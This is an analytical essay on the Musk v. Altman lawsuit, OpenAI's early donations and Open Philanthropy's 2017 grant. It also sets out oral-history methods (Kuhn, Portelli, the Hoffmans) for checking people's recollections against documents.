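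Documents from 2018 and 2019 raise questions about how candid Altman was with Musk, his largest early donor. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk resigned, Altman shared plans for a "new commercial venture" with Microsoft. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could become a closed, profit-making one. The plans immediately struck Scott as a problem, though he had no quarrel with OpenAI.

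A year later, Altman emailed Musk that OpenAI had raised its first round of investment and that "all investors are clear that they should never expect a profit". This may have been a fair warning about the risk. But investors could earn a great deal before they reached the limit on their returns, and the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high that limit was. Anyone who relied on the email as a contemporaneous document would get a misleading idea of the investment.

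Musk's lawyer Steven Molo attacked Altman's general honesty, citing critical testimony from former colleagues, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said that Altman had not always told the truth. The testimony is a reason to check what Altman says, but it concerns other events and can't establish what he told Musk in 2017.

In September 2017, while considering Musk's terms, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that after Brockman disclosed the value of his stake, Molo confronted him with this line and asked why he hadn't given most of the stake to OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

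The line shows that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth, as he was again that November when he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". But the line doesn't show that money was his main reason for refusing Musk. In the September notes, he objected that Musk's terms would ruin both "the economics" and "our ability to choose". He could hardly have foreseen in 2017 what his stake would be worth in 2026, and a reader who knows its value can easily mistake his question for a plan.

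### The verdict and the appeal

A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that neither side had produced a conclusive document. The judge had said that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". Swift (2026), in *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call*, reported that the verdict form began with three questions about whether Musk had sued in time. The jury went no further than those questions, so it didn't have to say whom it believed.

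On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the case at once, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding. A verdict of this kind concerns timing rather than purpose, according to legal scholars writing in University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. Nobody ruled on whether the founders had promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, or whether they broke such a promise.

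The verdict doesn't establish when Musk knew, either. As the judge had explained in January, a time limit can start when a person *should* have discovered the wrong, even if he didn't. The jurors could have believed everything Musk said about his three phases and still decided that he should have read the four-page term sheet in his inbox. Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* says the jury agreed that Musk knew what OpenAI had done, which is more than the finding requires.

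According to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk dismissed the outcome as "a calendar technicality" and wrote, "I will be filing an appeal with the Ninth Circuit," the federal appeals court for California. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge suggested Musk would struggle on appeal because the timing was a question of fact. The Decoder used the headline "Elon Musk appeals", but its article reports only that he had announced an appeal. The Ninth Circuit's records would show whether he filed one.

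## Do funders' later explanations match what they gave and wrote at the time?

Musk's lawsuit was about donations, but published figures for how much he donated range from nothing to $100 million. People can agree about every payment and still disagree about which ones to count as donations. Memories of payments should still be easier to check than memories of promises, because payments leave records.

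### The billion-dollar announcement

In late 2015 Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk told them by email that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in its reply to Musk's first lawsuit, but the main text of the reply leaves out a short sentence, "This is real," that Fortune (2024) printed. Without that sentence, the email reads like a publicity idea, and readers miss that Musk was also assuring his co-founders that the money was there. OpenAI gained little from the cut, since the sentence makes Musk's later shortfall look worse.

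The announcement named nine funders: Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the technology company Infosys and YC Research. OpenAI said they had committed $1 billion "in total" but gave no individual amounts or deadline. It also did not mention that Musk had offered to cover any shortfall.

Misreporting of the pledge began on the day of the launch, when Fortune (2015) wrote of "the $1 billion donated". More than ten years later, Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a commitment by Musk to give as much as $1 billion. The announcement includes no such commitment, but Musk came close to making one in his private email, and he conceded at the trial that he had said he would commit up to a billion, according to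 The Verge's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters seem to have attributed the private promise to the public document.

### What arrived

OpenAI told the court that its tax filings show about $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020. That is 13% of the $1 billion, and $30 million of it came from Open Philanthropy, which was not one of the nine funders, so the nine gave at most about $103 million between them.

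TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) went through the filings donor by donor. Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million and then forgave the loan. Reid Hoffman's foundation gave about $6 million. YC Research gave nothing, and TechCrunch found no record of a gift from Thiel, though he could have given anonymously. Infosys confirmed it had donated but wouldn't say how much.

TechCrunch's account appears to put two large gifts to OpenAI in 2019, the last $10 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. But OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists the previous year's contributions as $33.58 million. A charity may record the full value of a pledge in the year the donor makes it, even if some payments arrive later, which could explain the difference. So someone who remembers $40 million arriving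 in 2019 could be right despite the smaller figure on the form.

Taken literally, Musk's promise to cover the rest would have cost him around $900 million. He told the court that he gave less because he began to lose trust in his co-founders around 2017. His ultimatum of September 2017 supports this as his reason for stopping, but the loss of trust doesn't explain why he gave so little before then. He had been giving $5 million a quarter and about $3 million a year in rent. At that rate, he would have needed more than forty years to reach a billion. He may have intended to give more later, since the founders expected to spend little at first.

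OpenAI was short of money when Musk stopped funding it. Lopatto and Lawler reported Altman's testimony that it had "an extremely short runway of cash" and that in 2018 it raised just under $50 million towards a goal of $100 million. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations while Musk withheld funding.

### From $100 million to nothing

| Date | Source | Musk's contribution |
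|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk on Twitter | "~$100M", and a week later "the first $100M" |
| May 2023 | Musk on CNBC | "on the order of $50 million" |
| March 2024 | OpenAI's post | Less than $45 million |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's court motion | No cash donations to OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Judge's order | About $38 million |
| April 2026 | Musk in court | $38 million "in strict monetary terms" |

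The judge's order, published by FindLaw, has the clearest breakdown, including $12.7 million for office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. That leaves about $25 million, or five of the quarterly gifts. Three of those gifts in 2016 would match TechCrunch's finding that a single contributor, very likely Musk, gave $15 million that year to YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator that passed money on to OpenAI. Two more in 2017 would account for the rest.

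Musk testified that he "continued to donate over $10 million" after his co-founders reassured him about the non-profit, as Lopatto and Robertson reported. His quarterly gifts had stopped in 2017, but rent explains the figure. The order says that he paid just under $10 million in rent after he left the board in February 2018, and a few earlier months of rent would bring the total above $10 million, so his figure was about right. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) was less accurate when it reported that, according to OpenAI, he gave the full $38 million before leaving the board.

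OpenAI's claim that Musk made no cash donations depends on who legally owned the money. At first OpenAI had no tax-exempt status, so Musk gave to YC.org. Later he used *donor-advised funds*, accounts run by a charity that takes ownership of a gift while the donor recommends where to send it. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had therefore donated to YC.org and the funds, not to OpenAI. The judge noted that nobody had identified a case in which they failed to pass on his money as directed. Six months after filing the motion, OpenAI said publicly that he had donated $38 million, "spent exactly as intended". The lawyers had used a narrow definition of a donation because it might have ended the case, not because anyone's memory had changed.

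The drop from $45 million to $38 million is harder to explain. OpenAI had said "less than $45M", which is true of $38 million. Fortune (2025) wrote "around $45 million", and *OpenAI Can't Ax Musk's Fraud Claim Over For-Profit Plan* (Eslinger, 2026) still gave $45 million eight days before the judge's order. Journalists may have dropped the "less than", or one side may have counted something that the court left out. The Tesla cars that Musk gave to OpenAI's staff can't account for most of the difference, because the filings value them and their upgrades at about $262,000.

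Musk's contributions in money don't total $100 million however they are counted. The $38 million figure already includes the rent and the payments made through other organizations. OpenAI says other donors gave over $90 million, so at most about $43 million of its recorded contributions came from Musk. By that count, even the $50 million figure he gave on CNBC was too high, though he said he wasn't sure of the exact number.

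In his first tweet, quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk complained that OpenAI had turned his gift into a for-profit worth $30 billion. A larger gift made the complaint stronger, which gave him a possible motive to exaggerate but doesn't prove that he did. He may instead have confused his gift with the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise. Two months later he halved the figure. TechCrunch had sent its findings to his representative several weeks before he did, so somebody may have looked up the payments for him.

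At the trial, Musk said he had also contributed his reputation and ideas. The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand* reports that he argued his total contribution exceeded $100 million in intangible terms. Bloomberg and The Verge covered the same exchange without mentioning that total. Musk's name surely helped OpenAI recruit, but when he wrote "I donated the first $100M" in 2023, he gave no sign that he was counting mostly his reputation.

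### Why Open Philanthropy gave $30 million

Open Philanthropy explained its grant to OpenAI in the month it made the grant, so later explanations can be compared with that one. It wrote that it would pay OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in "general support", meaning that OpenAI could spend the money as it liked. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance jointly with another director. The staff wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership" rather than on the money.

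Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The staff also hoped to understand AI research better and to get to know leading researchers. They defended the size of the grant by saying that OpenAI would quite likely be an extraordinarily important organisation if AI transformed the world within twenty years.

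Open Philanthropy also disclosed a reservation. OpenAI had stressed distributing AI broadly at its launch, and Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks or increase them, for example if some breakthroughs had to be kept secure. OpenAI had since said it expected to keep some technology private for safety reasons. Open Philanthropy's staff no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, but wouldn't be surprised if new ones arose.

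The grant page doesn't discuss whether the grant might speed up OpenAI's work or a race between companies, which is now the main objection to the grant. Staff may have considered this privately, but they were unlikely to call OpenAI's success a danger on a page that OpenAI reviewed before publication. Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI, is another reason to look for evidence beyond the public summary.

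Karnofsky's later explanation gives the same main purpose as the original, though it doesn't repeat every reason on the page. In the January 2023 podcast in which he dated the grant to 2016, he said that the board seat was meant to let Open Philanthropy "help with their governance at a crucial early time in their development". He called the time "early" with the benefit of knowing what came later. He also acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world.

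*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) was already describing the grant as the price of a board seat in spring 2017. (Its author is not the donor Reid Hoffman.) A commenter on the post considered another explanation, that the money was really for a safety programme at OpenAI that internal politics made hard to fund. The commenter said this would be a pleasant surprise, but would make the grant write-up "a gross misrepresentation".

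That comment is useful for checking how people now remember the grant. Someone who recalls Open Philanthropy giving OpenAI $30 million for safety research is wrong about the grant's terms. The error is understandable, because OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research.

### Did the grant speed up a race?

The grant's most detailed defence comes from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation, Good Ventures, funds Open Philanthropy's grants. He was the forum commenter who was unsure what he could share "for legal reasons". In March 2023, he wrote that he had gone back to messages from around 2016 and talked to Karnofsky before answering. Most participants check less than this, but talking to Karnofsky means that their two accounts are no longer independent.

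Moskovitz's recollection of a friendly invitation from Altman is plausible, since Altman had wanted him to help govern the lab as early as June 2015. It also fits the write-up, in which the general grant was Open Philanthropy's idea. But Altman's tone doesn't show how much OpenAI needed the money, since an applicant can sound relaxed even when short of funds.

Moskovitz dismissed the idea that OpenAI wouldn't have started without the grant. He was right, because it had launched fifteen months earlier. But most critics claim instead that the money helped OpenAI move faster and so sped up AI progress generally. Moskovitz thought it more likely that without the grant OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company earlier. Or, he suggested, the original funders might have given more.

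TechCrunch took his remark "My hope is we actually slowed acceleration by participating" to mean that he had "soured on the effort". But he was defending the grant in that forum discussion, and he added that he was sceptical of the view that it had increased acceleration. He was expressing a hope about the grant's effects, not claiming that anyone had intended it to slow OpenAI down, and the 2017 page doesn't mention that aim.

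The financial records support the critics more than Moskovitz allowed. The $30 million was more than a fifth of what the non-profit raised by 2020. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017 and $30.6 million in 2018, so a single year's payment was larger than the 2017 bill and about a third of the 2018 bill.

Moskovitz noted that OpenAI could "in theory" have drawn on up to $1 billion from its original funders. Another participant in the discussion compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs, say, $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. On those invented odds, the $103 million from other funders would have given OpenAI about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^103), and Open Philanthropy's grant would have raised it to about 74%. With the full $1 billion, at least one success would have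 been almost certain with or without the grant.

The effect of the grant depends partly on whether the $1 billion was available, and later evidence suggests that it wasn't. Altman testified that in 2018 the organisation missed its fundraising target by half, and that Good Ventures was among its major donors. Altman had reason to emphasise the harm from Musk's withdrawal, but the tax filings also show that the $1 billion never came. This makes it less likely that the original funders would have replaced the grant.

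Moskovitz's main suggestion may still be right. The founders were discussing a for-profit company within months of the grant, and having less cash might have pushed them to start one sooner. Investors might then have given OpenAI more money than Open Philanthropy did, or turned it down. Old emails can't show which would have happened, because nobody tried starting the company sooner.

### Was it a good decision?

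A bad result doesn't prove that a grant was unwise given what people knew at the time. Anyone judging this grant today knows that OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy thought that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its description of a leading laboratory working towards transformative AI, and that Vicarious, a start-up on whose board Moskovitz sat, might also fit. A critic who remembers it as obvious that OpenAI would start a race may be forgetting how uncertain its prospects looked.

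Later events also affect how people read the personal disclosures. Dario and Daniela Amodei later helped found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, and Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest when he left OpenAI's board. The relationships were a fair reason for concern in 2017, but Anthropic didn't exist yet, so nobody could have objected to a link with it. Some critics now say the grant's real failure was Open Philanthropy's loss of the board seat, which is mostly a criticism of decisions made years later.

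Funders can misremember in the opposite direction. Open Philanthropy's statement about OpenAI's importance was conditional on AI arriving sooner than expected, but staff could easily come to remember it as a prediction that OpenAI would succeed. Moskovitz at least acknowledged in 2023 that over about five years he had come to expect advanced AI sooner.

Some criticisms don't depend on hindsight. Hoffman objected to the cost of the board seat within weeks. The write-up cites *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex that questioned OpenAI's strategy soon after the launch, so Open Philanthropy's staff knew that informed people had doubts. Critics who raised such objections in 2017 can point to what they wrote, but those who only remember having them may be misremembering, as the students did when they recalled their predictions about Nixon's meetings.

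The first question Open Philanthropy set for later review of the grant was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. Moskovitz's public answer was that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them, which describes effort rather than results. Another commenter remembered hearing from an Open Philanthropy researcher that the seat had led to positive changes, but a confidentiality agreement prevented the researcher from describing them, so this second-hand recollection has no details to check.

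Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more deeply when its three years ended, which would have been in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. If the staff wrote those reviews down, the records would be better evidence, because they would show what Open Philanthropy thought the board seat had achieved before anyone knew how much the answer would matter.

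## How should a recollection be collected and checked against documents?

By 1961, many of the physicists who had created quantum physics were old, and several of the most famous had just died. Two American learned societies set up a project to collect the survivors' papers and record their memories. To lead it, they chose Thomas Kuhn, a historian with a doctorate in physics who soon became famous for his theory of scientific revolutions. Kuhn found the work "frustrating as hell", but the American Institute of Physics (AIP) later used his interviews as a model for its own.

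### What the physicists had forgotten

Kuhn, Heilbron and colleagues interviewed more than ninety people, mainly to learn where the interviewees' ideas had come from. Potters (2026), in *Why would you expect me to remember that?*, quotes Kuhn's complaint that almost nobody could tell them much about this. Most of the events had happened over forty years earlier.

Niels Bohr misremembered how he developed his 1913 model of the atom, which accounted for the Balmer formula describing the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. Kuhn and his colleague John Heilbron suspected from Bohr's letters that he had worked out a detailed model some time before he saw that the formula was relevant. Bohr called their questions "silly" and insisted that he could have done no significant work on models without the formula. Documents that turned up later proved that he had. Kuhn and Heilbron wrote that such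 errors were typical, and that scientists couldn't recall, or even imagine, having done work that physics had since discarded. AI safety researchers may have the same difficulty with approaches that their field has abandoned.

The physicists were much better at recalling the people and institutions around them, and gave what Kuhn's team called "a living and often a moving picture" of that world. The team hadn't expected this and often failed to ask more. James Franck's 1914 experiment with Gustav Hertz is often seen as the first confirmation of Bohr's model, although their paper didn't mention Bohr. Franck told Kuhn that he had come across Bohr's work in 1916, while lying paralysed in a military hospital. Kuhn didn't ask how he had got hold of it there, but did ask whether he had really not even heard of Bohr's idea before joining the army. Franck replied that he knew he hadn't heard of Bohr's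 paper when he and Hertz wrote theirs, but didn't know whether he had heard of it between then and the war. This is about as good an answer as an interviewer can get, because Franck separated what he was sure of from what he wasn't.

Bohr's case also shows that timing matters. Kuhn and Heilbron could challenge him only with hints because the decisive papers had not yet turned up, and he died in November 1962, the day after his last session. Historians of science still face disagreements between witnesses and documents, which Hoddeson (2006), in *The conflict of memories and documents*, treats as one of the practical dilemmas of oral history.

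### The death of Luigi Trastulli

On 17 March 1949, police in the Italian steel town of Terni shot dead Luigi Trastulli, a 21-year-old worker, as he and others left the factory to protest against Italy joining NATO. When the historian Alessandro Portelli interviewed workers in the town decades later, more than half placed the death in 1953, when there was street fighting after mass dismissals at the steelworks (Portelli, 1981, *The Peculiarities of Oral History*).

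So many people made the same mistake that ordinary forgetting seemed an unlikely explanation. Portelli (1989), in *Historia y memoria*, argues that the workers had reasons to move the death. In 1949 many had wanted to hit back at the police, and they felt humiliated when their leaders restrained them. In 1953 they did fight, behind barricades. Moving the death to 1953 meant that they had responded to it, and gave it a cause that seemed big enough. By the time of the interviews, the Communist Party had also come to accept NATO, so it was awkward to remember a comrade who had died opposing it.

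These explanations are Portelli's interpretation, and he had no way to test them. But when he told the people he interviewed the correct year, most simply went on with their stories. Antonina Colombi worked out from her daughter's age that the shooting must have happened in about 1950, which was nearly right. But she still thought the dismissals had caused the protest, so she moved the first dismissals back by more than two years.

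Portelli concluded that an error can itself be a historical fact, because it shows what an event has come to mean to people. He still treated the date as a matter of fact, and he wanted historians to check oral accounts as strictly as any other source before looking for meaning in the mistakes. If people in AI safety remember the launch of OpenAI as the end of an era of cooperation, that is good evidence of how they see the launch now, even if there was never much cooperation to end. But it is easy to read too much into an error. Portelli had found a pattern across dozens of people, whereas one person who gets one date wrong may just have a poor memory for dates.

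### Checking an account claim by claim

Most recollections contain several claims, some of which may be true and others false, so the first step is to separate them. Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a speciesist in 2015 contains at least four claims: that Page called him that, that it happened in 2015, that it happened before anyone proposed OpenAI, and that OpenAI exists because of it.

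The next step is to list every known telling by the date on which the person spoke or wrote, which may be much earlier than the publication date. Details that appear only in late tellings may have come from news coverage or other people. But an account that never changes can still be wrong. The oral historian Alice Hoffman interviewed a steelworker, John Mullen, about his employer's attempts to make him spy on his union. She later found an anonymous interview in a 1940 book that matched his account almost word for word. Yet his story differed in places from most of the other evidence, including a Senate committee's findings. Hoffman and Hoffman (1990), in *Archives of Memory*, therefore distinguish *reliability* (telling the same story each time) from *validity* (agreeing with other evidence about what happened).

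The simplest way to find out who heard what from whom is to ask each witness how they know about an event, whom they have discussed it with and what they have read about it. Shared mistakes or identical wording can also reveal borrowing.

The researcher then looks for the earliest record of each claim. It should date from the time of the events, which rules out memoirs. Portelli describes an American historian who scoffed at the idea of recording a former Communist leader's memories of the 1950s, but admitted that he would have trusted a written memoir of the same years until someone proved it wrong, even though the delay would have been the same.

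Rule 803(5) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, on "recorded recollection", allows a lawyer to read a witness's old notes aloud to the jury if the witness once knew about the matter but can no longer remember it well enough to testify fully and accurately. The witness must have made or approved the notes while the matter was fresh in their memory, and the notes must accurately reflect what the witness knew. Historians can apply the same conditions to a diary entry or an email. An email about a meeting that the writer only heard about would not meet them, because the writer had no first-hand knowledge of the meeting.

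The order of events is often the strictest test of a recollection, since a cause has to come before its effect. This test works best when at least one of the events has a firm date. Without one, a person who is sure of a cause can shift the dates of both events until they fit, as Colombi's reasoning shows.

Finally, each claim gets a grade of its own. It is *confirmed* if a record from the time or an independent account supports it, *contradicted* if good evidence rules it out, and *unsupported* if there is neither. For Musk's testimony, the grades come out like this:

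| Claim | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Page called Musk a speciesist | Tegmark, who was there, published it in 2017 | Confirmed |
| He did so in 2015 | Tegmark dated the quarrel to 18 July 2015 | Confirmed, though Isaacson gives 2013 |
| He did so before anyone proposed OpenAI | Altman proposed the lab by email on 25 May 2015 | Contradicted, if Musk means the July quarrel |
| OpenAI exists because of the insult | Only Musk's own later accounts | Unsupported |

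An unsupported claim may well be true. Only Musk knows how much the insult affected him, and he could have felt its effect without writing to anyone about it. Grades can also change. For example, if a letter showed that Page had used the word in 2014, the claim about the order of events would no longer be contradicted, but Musk's date would be in doubt.

A single verdict on the whole account would hide these differences. Tegmark confirms the insult but never made the story's claim about causes, so his confirmation isn't enough to call the whole story "true". Calling it "false" because of Altman's email would mean rejecting a quarrel that really happened.

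### When two accounts count as one

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether accounts are independent. Suppose a historian thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. A witness then supports the claim, and witnesses like this one are four times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

If a second, equally reliable witness independently supports the claim, their account multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second witness got the claim from the first, they would repeat it whether or not it was true. Their account then multiplies the odds by one, and the probability stays at 80% however many more people repeat the story.

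Many real cases fall in between. A guest at Musk's party may remember the quarrel but also have read Tegmark's book. If the guest's account is one and a half times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 4:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%. Nobody can measure such figures for a real witness, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing how far counting the same source twice can mislead a researcher.

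Witnesses can make the same mistake without copying one another. If a historian counted ten Terni workers who dated the shooting to 1953 as independent witnesses, and each account multiplied the odds by 4, even odds would become more than a million to one in favour of the wrong year. Some of the workers may have picked up the date from one another, but they also shared the same humiliation in 1949 and the same pride in 1953, which could have led them to the same error separately. The same can happen with people who worked at one company and share an interest in its reputation.

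### How documents mislead

Documents need as much care as witnesses. Heller (2023) writes in *Rethinking Historical Methods in Organization Studies* that archival historians look for the bias in a source, analyse it and then use it. The bias may be useful because it shows what the writer wanted readers to believe.

People often write for effect. Musk wanted OpenAI to announce a billion dollars partly so that it wouldn't sound "hopeless", and Altman's early emails were sales pitches to a billionaire. Even routine records can make those who keep them look good. The psychologist Howard Hoffman, Alice's husband, served in a mortar company in the Second World War, and he and Alice compared his memories with the company's daily log. When a brush fire forced his platoon to flee its position, whoever kept the log stressed how quickly the guns were ready to fire again. Hoffman remembered thinking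 that the officer in charge should have foreseen the danger and planned for it.

Some documents are recollections or hearsay in written form. The police report on Trastulli's death begins by stating that it is based on "verbal information". The next day, two national newspapers printed accounts of the shooting that matched almost phrase for phrase. Portelli concluded that both had paraphrased a text from the police, so the two articles count as a single source that isn't neutral. Errors can also pass from memory into scholarship. A careful book about the Terni steelworks wrongly placed the death among the struggles of 1953 because its author had relied on what workers told him.

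Legal disputes distort the record because people facing a court choose their words to win, and lawyers choose which papers to release. After Trastulli's death, union officials were charged with holding an unauthorised demonstration. They denied that there had been one, saying the men were simply leaving work together, and the court acquitted them. Thirty years later Bruno Zenoni, a local Communist leader, told Portelli that there had been a demonstration and that they had organised it. The police had reported placards and leaflets, which fits his account. His memory was more accurate on this point than the court's finding. By then the defence had also shaped other people's memories. Some workers remembered the shooting as happening at the end of a shift, when a crowd at the gates would have been normal, though it happened at half past ten in the morning.

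In *Musk v. Altman*, each side cut the notes of the same phone call to suit its case. A researcher should look for the longest available version of any exhibit and record every gap in it and who released it. Passages that hurt the side that released them deserve particular attention, because that side had no reason to select them. Private writing such as Brockman's journal isn't written for an audience, but a reader can mistake a passing thought in it for a decision.

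Web pages are even harder to check, because their owners can change them without leaving a trace. OpenAI's current copy of its launch announcement is missing the word "safely", and the date on FLI's open letter is nine months too late. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated snapshots of web pages, which can often show when a page changed, but only if a person or program saved it in time. Pictures need the same check, since an organiser was pasted into the Puerto Rico photograph.

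The hardest gap to notice is a message that nobody wrote or kept. Alice Hoffman took up oral history after collecting the papers of Pennsylvania's labour unions and finding them full of notes such as "Proceed as we discussed on the phone." The papers showed what the unions had decided but rarely why. Much of OpenAI's early correspondence has the same weakness, since a message that mentions a "great call" doesn't record what was said on it.

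Before treating an omission as evidence, a historian should ask whether the writer would have known about the event and had a reason to mention it, and whether the message would have survived and become public. The published emails of 2015 don't mention the founders' summer dinner, but this should not count as evidence, because the guests could talk about it in person and the emails became public through a lawsuit about something else. A charity has to report its contributions, however, so the absence of most of the promised billion dollars from OpenAI's tax filings is strong evidence that most of it never arrived.

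### A caption that a soldier corrected

In April 1945, Howard Hoffman saw the aftermath of a massacre near the German town of Gardelegen, where guards had shut political prisoners in a barn, set it on fire and shot those who tried to escape. His company's log doesn't mention it. In 1978, he and Alice visited Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, and saw a photograph of the scene. The caption described Gardelegen as a concentration camp where 150 prisoners had been killed. Hoffman was sure this was wrong and said that it had been a barn and that about 1,000 people had died.

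Back in the United States, the Hoffmans found a report of the massacre in a May 1945 issue of *Life*, with photographs and the figure of 1,000. They sent their findings to Yad Vashem, which replied that it would correct the captions.

This is a good example of memory correcting a document, but Hoffman's exact figure is less secure than the rest of what he remembered. Another American soldier who went to the site also described a barn, and he put the number of prisoners at more than six hundred. Both men's figures are far above 150, so Hoffman was right about what mattered. The only source for his exact figure that is clearly separate from his memory is that issue of *Life*. He remembered seeing it after the war, so he may have got the number from the magazine.

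He also nearly dismissed a true memory. In 1982 he recalled that some of the dead wore striped clothes, then added that he might be making this up from films. The Hoffmans at first agreed, because the magazine had printed pictures of prisoners in stripes next to those of the barn. Then they found photographs that a corporal had taken at the scene, which showed some of the bodies in striped clothing. A witness who doubts a memory in this way is being careful, but the doubt can also be wrong.

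### Asking without prompting

The Hoffmans' study is one of the best guides to interviewing because it separated what Howard could remember unaided from what he said after seeing documents. In 1978 Alice asked him to tell her about the war, and interrupted only to clarify or expand on what he said. She did the same in 1982, and between the two sets of interviews he tried to avoid war films and books. She waited until both sets were finished to show him the company's log, photographs and other records, a few at a time, and recorded his reaction to each.

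The two accounts were nearly identical. Most of what Alice could check had happened much as he said, though he was poor at exact dates and places and put some events in the wrong order. He believed a patrol had never come back, but the log showed that it had returned within days. A photograph showed him in an amphibious vehicle, apparently enjoying himself. He had no memory of the trip, and studying the picture hundreds of times didn't bring it back.

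Interviewers often bring documents in the hope of jogging a witness's memory. For Howard, they hardly ever did. The log revived old emotions but no new events, and a visit to a base where he had served helped little. Very specific cues sometimes worked. When he left out a story in 1982 that he had told in 1978, Alice said the single word "rabbit", and he told it again almost exactly as before. (While on guard duty, he had shot at a noise in a jeep that turned out to be a rabbit.)

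Interviewers therefore seem to lose little by showing documents only after the free account, and doing so protects the evidence, because once a witness has read an old email, neither the witness nor the interviewer can be sure which details come from memory. People preparing to testify usually read the emails first, so a founder's testimony in 2026 is a poor test of what that founder would have remembered without them. However, the Hoffmans studied only one man, a research psychologist interviewed by his wife, so their results show what is possible but not what is typical.

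When Alice asked Howard in 1982 to start his account near the end of the war, he became confused about whether events had taken place in France or Germany, and left out several stories. Letting people begin where they like and go forwards is safer. Alice also let him wander away from two important incidents he had begun to describe, and had to interview him again about one of them in 1988.

Preparation helps an interviewer notice such gaps. In *Gathering the human stories of science*, Good (2017) allows at least thirty hours for preparation, including time to read the person's CV, any autobiographical writing and a good selection of their research. He also recommends asking the person who else to interview and whether they have kept letters or other papers. But an interviewer who knows the documents well can easily ask only about what is in them, as Kuhn did with Franck.

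Open questions allow unexpected answers and reveal less of what the interviewer has in mind. "How did OpenAI get its name?" is better than "Did Musk choose the name?" Portelli warns that people tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear. Forrest Pogue, who interviewed American soldiers for the army during the Second World War, saw an extreme case of this. When he and his colleagues asked what time an attack had begun, some veterans asked what time it was *supposed* to have begun and gave that as their answer.

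Pogue's team found it better to ask how long after the artillery barrage the men had moved forward, because the artillery had recorded its times precisely. The same method would work for Musk's quarrel with Page. An interviewer could ask, "What was going on between Google and DeepMind at the time?" The answer might include a detail that places the quarrel before or after the sale, which has a known date. Asking "Was it 2013 or 2015?" invites a guess and reveals which dates are in dispute.

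A later interview lets people add to their account and shows which parts of it are stable. Portelli found that people often speak more freely once they trust the interviewer. New details may be real memories prompted by a better question, or they may come from something like a podcast. Few people in AI could avoid the subject for four years as Howard Hoffman did, so an interviewer should ask what they have read, watched and discussed since the last session.

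### What happens to the recording

An interview transcript can differ from what was said. AIP usually has its interviews transcribed, then the interviewer edits the text for clarity and the interviewee edits it further. In the notice on its *Philip Morrison* interview, AIP advises readers to whom the transcript is important to consult earlier versions or listen to the tape. According to Good, some interviewees remove passages that are too critical of a colleague or relative, or ask AIP to hold them back for a time.

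There are good reasons to let people correct their transcripts, and they might refuse to speak otherwise. But corrections can destroy evidence of what people misremember. If Karnofsky had been able to correct the transcript of his podcast interview, he might have looked up the date of the OpenAI grant and changed 2016 to 2017. That would have made the transcript more accurate about the grant but hidden what he had remembered. Interviewers can preserve this evidence by keeping the original transcript unchanged, putting dated corrections beside it, and noting what the person consulted before making them.

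The interviewer's questions belong in the transcript too. Portelli points out that when a publisher cuts them, readers think the person would have said the same thing to anyone. He also thinks no transcript can replace the recording, since the same words can mean opposite things in different tones. Musk's joking admission that he is a speciesist would look serious to someone who read only the words.

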